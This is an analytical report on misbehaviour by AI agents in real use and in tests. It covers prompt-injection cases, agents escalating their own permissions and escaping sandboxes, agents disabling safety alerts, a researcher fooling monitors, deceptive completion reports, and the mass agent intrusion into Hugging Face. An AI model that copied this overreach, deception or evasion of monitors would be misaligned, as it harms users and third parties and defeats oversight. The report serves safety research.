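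Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when asked for the email's contents, it disclosed the whole message, including the number. Two agents had a pointless conversation for about an hour after a researcher told each to answer the other. When someone asked Ash to watch a file for changes, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete.

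In most of these cases, someone was deliberately misleading the agent. They are evidence of poor judgement about whose requests to follow, and only the case of the background programs resembles harm that nobody intended. The agents showed little initiative. They rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

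The study can't show how often attacks succeed, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt. They set out to show that weaknesses exist, which takes only one example. The failed attempts they did record include more than 14 variations on fake authority tags and repeated requests to forge an email's sender, all of which the agents refused.

The live agents faced opponents who learned from failed attempts. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that he could edit. Ash refused to act on his planted instructions about half the time, but he reworded them after each refusal, and eventually Ash complied in every case. Several researchers failed to pass themselves off as Ash's owner before one of them opened a new private channel under the owner's name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempts and let the impostor wipe its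 memory files. By contrast, most ROGUE-AI rebuilds of prompt injection try one fixed text a few times, so their low rates are weak evidence about an attacker who has time to keep revising the text.

### Where a rebuild departs from the event

The accuracy of a rebuild is limited by the report it is based on. For the Kiro and Terraform deletions, the reports include the harmful command but little of the preceding conversation and tool output, so the experimenters had to guess the rest. Their failure to reproduce either case may mean that current models would avoid the mistake, or that they guessed wrong. The Lobstar Wilde rebuild is built around a token amount in the wrong unit. Pash attributed the incident to a crashed session that had lost track of an existing balance, so the rebuild tests a different hazard from the one he described.

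To measure how much such guesses affect the results, Wang and colleagues had a second model rebuild 11 incidents from the catalogue records without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were nearly the same, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But the results matched for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the harm recurred and the hazard caused it. The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

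Some of the 32 supported verdicts have weaknesses. In five, the control differed from the incident copy in ways besides the hazard, and two others concern the mail servers that copy everything. At least 25 have neither problem.

The models may also be more careful than usual, or less careful, when a scene looks artificial. Given the opening of each of the 108 rebuilds, three models could name the real incident behind only 12, and those 12 gave similar results to the rest. It is therefore unlikely that the models were mostly recalling news stories, but they may still have recognised that the shop or mailbox was a simulation.

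Finally, a rebuild starts with the hazard already in place, whereas the chance of harm in ordinary work also depends on how often agents meet such hazards. If an agent causes harm in 30 per cent of sessions with a shared live database, and one session in 100 has such a database, this hazard leads to harm in 0.3 per cent of all sessions. If only one session in 100,000 has one, the figure is 0.0003 per cent. Rebuilds can estimate how often agents cause harm when the hazard is present, but estimates of how often it is present have to come from records of real use.

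## Transcripts that users post of agents disobeying them

Some records of real use are public because people who catch an agent disobeying them often post screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected such posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and counted 698 incidents. Their employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now keeps a running count called the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute.

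### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word or phrase suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search terms included "disobey", "without permission" and "yikes", and the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. The study's abstract calls these "transcripts", but the search guaranteed only that each post had an image or a chat link.

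Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their images, and scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming-related behaviour in real use. Scores below five were for jokes, claims without evidence, behaviour the user had deliberately provoked, and cases that an ordinary error could explain just as well. About one in 205 posts, or 895, scored at least five.

Many of these posts described the same events, and 112 of them were about Yue's inbox. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand and ended up with 698 incidents.

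Some duplicates remain in the study's count. It counts five posts about Replit as five incidents, but by its own descriptions two report the deletion of Lemkin's database, two report a later case in which Replit wiped a codebase, and one rounds up several companies' failures. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data in July 2025, three months before the collection period began, so the study evidently dates incidents by when someone posted about them. A few such errors hardly affect the total.

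The scores matter more.

| Score | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour or with some doubt about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
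| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About 74 per cent of the incidents scored exactly at the threshold. A threshold of six would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of seven only 30. The scale also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a single act of disobedience will normally score no higher than six, however well the user documents it.

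### A blog post, a wiped drive and a gym class

The one incident that scored eight began when an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that accused him by name of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Its owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh and the owner both came forward and the blog post was public.

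Another user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache. It ran a delete command on the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder and destroyed years of photographs and client work. The loss was far worse than Shambaugh's, but the agent seems to have picked the wrong target, which is the most common cause of real harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue.

In a third case, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, deleted files in the process and told the user that the message had come from them. This looks like forgery, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) lists similar cases from the Observatory, including an agent that imitated its user's writing style in an order to delete a source-code folder. But the model may have been confused, because a language model works by continuing a text and can write a line in the user's voice by mistake,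 then treat it as the user's. The raw text that the model received would help to tell forgery from confusion because it contains markers separating the model's words from the user's, but screenshots rarely show them.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a mild case in which an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. The agent apologised but couldn't put the stranger back on the list.

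### How many of them were scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not say how many of the posts show scheming, though they could probably work it out, because their scoring model rated every post separately for misalignment and covertness. They write that scheming "does appear to be occurring in some instances", usually on a small scale, and that it is hard to establish conclusively in any single case. They list eight examples of "strategic deception", in which a system misleads someone to achieve a misaligned goal. In one, a user asked a model called Kimi to start Claude Opus. Kimi failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

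They found no examples in their other two categories of scheming, deliberate underperformance and pretending to be better aligned than one is, which they say is because both ideas belong to tests and training. They class the matplotlib case as strategic misalignment, which is "scheming-related" but not a category of scheming. This makes sense because the case involved a published blog post, which is not a typical example of concealment. They would therefore call at least eight but fewer than 698 of the incidents scheming. METR, which selects its cases more narrowly, does publish a comparable figure in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, where 25 of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception.

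Much of the press coverage did not make this distinction. Common Dreams, for example, reported nearly 700 incidents "of scheming". The Observatory's own terminology adds to the confusion. According to Eastern Eye, it defines a "loss of control" incident as one with clear evidence suggesting scheming or scheming-related behaviour, a definition that covers the gym booking.

Also, not all 698 incidents involve agents. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

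### Fast growth until March, then a dip

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the daily counts. In such a model, a daily coefficient β gives monthly growth of

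e^(30β) − 1

They found β = 0.013, a rise of about 47 per cent a month. When they allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, β fell to 0.008, or about 27 per cent a month. More talk about AI therefore accounts for only part of the rise.

As with ROGUE-AI's growth figures, the rise may simply reflect wider use of agents, which neither baseline measures. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, raises this reasonable objection. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and several new models built for agent work followed in February. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could have caused the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track whether models have become more inclined to scheme. Publicity may also have contributed, because the final month included the incident with Yue's inbox, and people who have just read about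 a famous case are more likely to post their own.

The Observatory's later figures make a steady worsening less likely. According to Sina, the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August. The last figure is 11.3 a day, just above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. At 47 per cent growth a month, the ten a day of February and early March would have risen to more than 60 by late July. Instead, the daily number roughly halved by June and then recovered. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) correctly reports that July's figure was almost double June's, but June was a low point.

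The cause of the swing is unclear. Agent use almost certainly grew between March and August, so incidents per session may have fallen, unless users had grown tired of posting or the Observatory had changed its search. The July rise might reflect new models or news of that month's attack on Hugging Face.

By 9 August the Observatory's total was 1,664. Eastern Eye and the title of Sina's article both date more than 1,600 incidents to 2026, but the article's text gives only the closing date, so the total may include some from late 2025. The Observatory includes events that older collections miss. It recorded 464 incidents in June and July, more than three times as many as Atherton counted, across all kinds of incident, in the AI Incident Database for May to July. But the two collections have different standards for inclusion, and few editors would add an incident as minor as one about a gym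 class.

### Who posts, and what a screenshot leaves out

Most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. The sample therefore favours coding agents over, say, agents in hospitals or government offices, as well as episodes dramatic enough to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that selection mainly hides incidents, because many users never post and companies often forbid their staff to share transcripts. They conclude that the true rate is "almost certainly higher" than their data suggest. The number of disobedient acts is surely higher than the number posted, but the data can't give a rate because they don't show how much people used agents overall.

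A shared chat link shows the conversation on the company's own website, so users cannot doctor it. For agents that work on a command line, the evidence is usually only a screenshot. The user decides where it begins, and it may leave out an earlier message that allowed the step the user is complaining about. The researchers told their scoring model to mark down posts with unclear context, and they looked into the background of some cases themselves. They compare their collection to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Like those reports, the posts can help identify problems that deserve investigation, but they provide less support for a count of confirmed cases. The researchers suggest contacting posters where more certainty is needed.

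Fuller accounts exist for a few of the incidents in the study, which includes five of the six accidents reconstructed earlier: Replit's deletion, Yue's inbox, Lobstar Wilde's gift, Grigorev's course platform and the Kiro outage. The study describes the destruction of Grigorev's platform as a "single misaligned action" by Claude Code, but Grigorev blames his own mistakes in his account, which the AI Incident Database carries. The study also says Lobstar Wilde fell for a manipulative request, whereas Pash found that a session had crashed. In both cases, the owner's fuller account makes the agent look more confused and less wilful. Famous accidents aren't a fair sample of the other 693 incidents, but they are a reason to expect that many of those would also look more ordinary if the agents' owners wrote them up at length.

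Shaffer Shane and colleagues largely accept this. They write that poor understanding of instructions could explain the worst harms they found, and they call the line between an agent that follows instructions badly and one that pursues other goals "inherently blurred". They also urge caution about incidents that rest on a model's written reasoning. The same caution should apply to agents' confessions, which are weak evidence of motive, as with Replit's agent. One agent in the study said it had faked data "so you'd stop being angry", and another admitted to a "control bias" when its user challenged it.

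### A language model as the judge

To test the scoring, two of the study's experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / 81

Here O_ij is the share of posts that one rater scored i and the other j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine, and it was also the most consistent with itself. Averaging its scores with another model's did not improve the result.

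This shows that Opus 4.6 can rank posts about as well as an expert, but the study's count depends on whether a post gets a four or a five. The kappa formula gives a disagreement between four and five 1/81 of the weight of one between zero and nine, so two raters could have a high kappa and still produce quite different numbers of incidents. The total is sensitive to this because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly five.

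A test on 52 posts is also too small to detect rare errors. Those posts were chosen to include examples of each behaviour, whereas almost all the posts in the main collection were irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a five or more to only one in 500 irrelevant posts, those errors would account for about 365 of the 895 posts that passed.

The researchers respond that they made the scoring conservative. They instructed the model to choose the lower of two scores when unsure and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. These instructions probably help, but the model did not always follow its prompt. It was told to give a zero to any post without a transcript, yet one of the study's incidents, about malicious software packages that an agent published, is based on an email exchange. Experts could resolve much of this doubt by rescoring a random sample of the 895 posts without seeing the model's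 scores.

### The harm in the transcripts

The best cases rest on what the agent did rather than on a motive or a confession. An agent based on Google's Gemini edited a settings file to change its own access from reading to writing. Another agent, after its operator had revoked its access to Discord, took over a second agent's account and kept posting. OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its permissions and wrote a file anyway. If the screenshots are genuine, each agent got around a limit someone had set, and no attacker told it to.

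Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă* quotes Shaffer Shane as rejecting the idea that misaligned and covert behaviour occurs only in tests. The transcripts are strong evidence that misaligned behaviour also occurs outside tests. They are weaker evidence for covert behaviour, because a false report of success may be a mistake rather than a lie, and users can only post deceptions they have noticed.

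Most of the harm was small or easy to undo, often because the agents were working on code that had backups. The most serious allegation is in a lawsuit, reported by Reuters, that links conversations with an OpenAI chatbot to a murder-suicide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say it isn't clear that the chatbot's alleged behaviour was scheming.

The study found no catastrophic case, which its harm scale defines as global and irrecoverable damage, and no incident scored nine. This finding is more reliable than most of the study's counts, because a global disaster would be widely known without a keyword search on X. It is much weaker evidence about serious harm inside a single company, where staff may not be free to post what they saw and the only record may be in the developer's own logs.

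## What developers and outside auditors find in agents' records

The companies that develop the most capable models also use them as agents for their own programming and research, and log what the agents do. These logs can include the model's *chain of thought* (the text it writes while working towards an answer), which users' screenshots often leave out. Outsiders seldom see the logs, but in February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and how staff used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is the broadest outside examination of such agents so far.

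### What METR saw at four companies

Each company gave METR access to its models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential facts could appear in the public report.

METR examined whether internal agents could start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity separately.

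According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as it is in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

The evidence on motive is less direct. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. This supports a narrower motive than the word "rogue" suggests. An agent that will cheat to complete a task might start unauthorised copies of itself if that helped, but it would have no obvious reason to keep them running afterwards.

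The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. Because the companies' best models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, METR thinks current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors this way.

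METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These are judgements about what agents could do. The most serious incidents METR collected only approached the severity required to start a minimal rogue deployment.

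### Forty-four incidents on two scales

Those incidents are in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR compiled for the report and has updated since. It contains 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, but 18 of the 44 cases come from its own tests of what the companies' models could do. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in those tests, and it chose the most interesting after a quick review.

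Another 24 incidents come from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use. The catalogue therefore contains between 13 incidents from deployment (just over half of the 24) and 26 (all 24 plus both anonymous cases). It does not include a count of the sessions in which they occurred.

Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. Thirteen involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven Claude Opus 4.7 and one Claude Opus 4.6. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post, and none comes from Google or Meta. As with ROGUE-AI's counts by vendor, the differences between companies partly reflect how much each one publishes. The count for each model also depends on how widely staff used it and how hard Anthropic looked for incidents, so these figures don't show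 that Mythos Preview misbehaves thirteen times as often as Opus 4.6.

METR grades every incident on two scales. *Overreach* measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) or using resources it wasn't meant to have. *Deception* covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

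Claude Opus 4.7 then rates each incident within its tier. For overreach, it estimates how hard the same act would have been for a human, and for deception, how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably. The invented agent that marked Harlow's address as verified and named a colleague as the checker would score on both scales, but probably low on deception, because asking the colleague would expose the lie.

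Neither scale measures damage. An agent that wiped a company's records by an honest mistake would not qualify for the catalogue, and a well-hidden cheat in a test could score high without hurting anyone. METR also warns that many incidents are hard to grade because public accounts of them contain very little information. The grader was a Claude model, which is slightly awkward because at least 21 of the 44 incidents involve Claude models, but METR publishes its prompts and scores so that others can check them.

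Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. METR collected only cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the count doesn't measure how often agents deceive users. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

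The finding about monitors had to be qualified within months. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents weakened and turned off alerts in an internal system meant to flag misbehaviour. This happened during two internal coding tasks, which were probably real work, and affected no outside party. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

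An agent might turn off an alert to hide something, which would be close to scheming, or because the alert was interfering with the program it had to repair, which would be a reckless shortcut. The agent's chain of thought would be the best available evidence of its reason.

### The limits of the audit

METR calls the exercise a pilot and describes its weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

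However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, though they did have that right under some of METR's earlier agreements. METR stands by the report's conclusions. The omissions probably favour the companies, so the report is better evidence of the problems it describes than of the absence of worse ones.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By mid-November it had published narrower work on single companies, but apparently no repeat with the four companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

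METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data, but it is about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why OpenAI paused a long-horizon model

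OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company gave its staff for limited, monitored use. The model could work autonomously for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access.

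However, the main examples in OpenAI's account don't come from ordinary staff work. One comes from an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub.

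The mistake resembles a prompt injection because the model gave the contest's instructions more weight than its user's order, although no attacker wrote those instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI had lost control of an unpublished research result, which is a real but mild harm.

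In the other example, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to get them from the evaluation's server, and when a security scanner blocked the attempt, it worked around the scanner. The case doesn't fit neatly under scheming, because the model concealed its action from the scanner but openly told the user what it was doing.

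Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause the agent and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Some apparent disobedience by long-horizon agents may therefore be forgetting, which was also Yue's explanation for her deleted emails.

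OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, a resource was missing, so the model logged in to other machines belonging to the same employee and tried unsuccessfully to enter colleagues' machines. In another, the model's commands kept hanging, so it issued one that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

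The replays began from real work but did not reproduce it exactly, because the model may act differently each time and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions, replays or misaligned actions there were. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account, and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

### What the misalignment reports add

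OpenAI began regular reporting under some pressure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the German wiki that the company's agents had taken over. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI promised a reporting framework.

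Under that framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a case and ask the company to consider publishing it, as Outlook India's *You Are Freed* explains. Technical staff then investigate and decide whether to disclose it, with a deadline for each step. This process makes it harder to ignore a case, but OpenAI still decides what to make public.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* places all six September reports in training and evaluation over the previous six months, so none appears to come from deployment. The "user" in the lake question and the search for earnings figures was probably part of a training or test exercise.

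Two of the reports concern the summaries that a model writes for itself during compaction. The 27 edited summaries mentioned earlier came from an unreleased research model, and the added text included the line "You are freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." OpenAI called this extremely rare but didn't give the total number of summaries. In the other report, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol in training wrote instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Some summaries included instructions to invent missing historical data without disclosing it.

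The GPT-5.6 Sol case comes closer to covert misalignment than most of the accidents during real work, because the model wrote down its intention to conceal. But a habit that appears during training may not remain in the released model, since developers use training partly to remove such habits. The case is therefore good evidence that the tendency can arise, but only weak evidence of what customers encounter.

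The remaining two reports describe agents that shared information where they shouldn't have. In one, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing input files. They never recovered the files. In the other, ITPro reports, agents that had been told to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident in which, according to Hindustan Times, an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, and nobody was harmed. The newspaper doesn't say whether the agent was deployed, in training or in a test, so the incident can't yet count as a deployment case.

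OpenAI suspects that the behaviour stems from training models to resist prompt injection. If so, the agent may have been reproducing the kind of attack it had learned to recognise, rather than seeking anyone's email. In a similar case earlier, during internal use at OpenAI, a model received hundreds of identical requests for the time and began replying with orders to delete login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion.

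In October, Anthropic published its own collection of cases from tests and staff use, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the cases by behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a fee to reach data. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an incident that clearly happened during testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to come up with example tasks for web pages and carry them out. It found a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and submitted it to the police through a form. The message was marked as spam and never reached the investigators. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out several sensitive actions but not submitting forms, so the case combines poor judgement with incomplete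 instructions. According to Exame, none of the cases in the collection involved customer data or Anthropic's internal systems.

### How many sessions the companies searched

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents provides the best count of how much real work was checked. A language model reads each *trajectory*, the step-by-step record of what an agent saw, wrote and did, and rates it for signs of misalignment. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

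There was roughly one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories if the total was 20 million, or one per 90,000 if it was 90 million. The rate of misaligned behaviour could be lower than the rate of alerts, because of the staff tests and because an alert can be wrong. It could also be higher. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a similar system for customers, warns that a flag doesn't establish that an agent acted against its instructions and that monitoring can miss problems.

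OpenAI checked its internal monitor against cases that employees had reported separately, and the monitor had flagged all of them, along with others. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because employees can report only what they notice. The monitor would be most valuable for catching behaviour that an agent had hidden from them.

Monitoring coverage is also uncertain. OpenAI had said that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. In a pilot test, METR estimated that the monitoring covered only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5, according to a Reuters report relayed in Ekonomichna Pravda's *Група з безпеки ШІ виявила недоліки у внутрішній системі моніторингу OpenAI*. The figures may describe different periods and kinds of traffic, so they don't necessarily conflict. But METR's estimate concerns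 the more capable models, for which a gap in monitoring matters most.

After Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests and training for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity.

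Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be a misleading failure rate, because only about 2 per cent of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to pass the first scan. A large search can also miss relevant records: Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a group of test runs with internet access, and one of the four incidents occurred in that group.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI that uses a reasoning model to search customers' conversations for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, based on how users respond. Unlike a search of posts on X, it can find complaints that users never made public. But the study concerns conversations with ChatGPT rather than with agents.

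### Misaligned behaviour at real work

Developers and METR have documented at least 13 cases of misaligned behaviour during real work, and probably more. No one has published a rate of such behaviour for long-horizon agents. The table leaves out the six September reports, the email scripts and Anthropic's October cases because they arose in training or tests, or their setting is unclear or mixed.

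| Evidence | What the agents did | Setting | Known harm | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incidents in METR's catalogue | 24 cases of acting against the user's intention, 21 from Anthropic's system cards | Mostly real use, METR believes | METR's scales do not measure it | None |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Kept looking for ways around restrictions | Limited internal use | None reported from staff use | None |
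| OpenAI's internal monitoring | About 1,000 moderate alerts, many from staff tests, and none at the highest level | Internal coding | None reported | Tens of millions of trajectories |
| OpenAI's October report | Weakened and turned off monitoring alerts | Two internal coding tasks, probably real work | No outside party affected | None |

The rows can't be added together, because an alert is not a confirmed incident. The first and third rows may also overlap, because METR took three of its incidents from an OpenAI blog post.

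The cases mostly fit the description in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI wrote that the most common failures were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have finished a task, and that deployed models had little opportunity for seriously harmful scheming. Agents that work for days with access to internal systems have more opportunity, but most of the known cases still look like attempts to complete a task by unauthorised means. The main reason to doubt this interpretation is OpenAI's unexplained October incident.

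The rate among long-horizon agents may also be much higher than the overall rate, because the table's single denominator counts a short coding session and a week's work as one trajectory each. Suppose 20 million trajectories included only 20,000 long ones, which produced 500 of the 1,000 alerts. The overall rate would be one in 20,000, but the long-horizon rate would be one in 40. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by publishing its alerts by session length and listing those from staff tests separately.

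## Agents that reached real systems during tests

In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute acted on the systems of people who had nothing to do with the tests. This report treats these cases separately from laboratory reconstructions because they involved real outsiders, and separately from deployment incidents because nobody had deployed the agents for real work and the testers had often removed safeguards on purpose. The testers kept the agents' written reasoning, which investigators of ordinary accidents seldom have. For each case, it helps to show how much the agent's access, its task and the model's choice to continue contributed.

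### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests agents' hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. On 7 July OpenAI began running the test on tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. The agents had improvised the board on a server meant only for supplying software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned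 to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took production credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository, but the change never reached a release. Dubach writes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. The agents also took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

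Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after an internal alert, and announced the link on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### Why so many agents joined the attack

Much of the trouble began with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before.

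ExploitGym's creators think an even larger share, 30 to 40 per cent, cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's models may have "solved" some of these because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it. The agents didn't know this. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Many already had the correct flag and could have submitted it.

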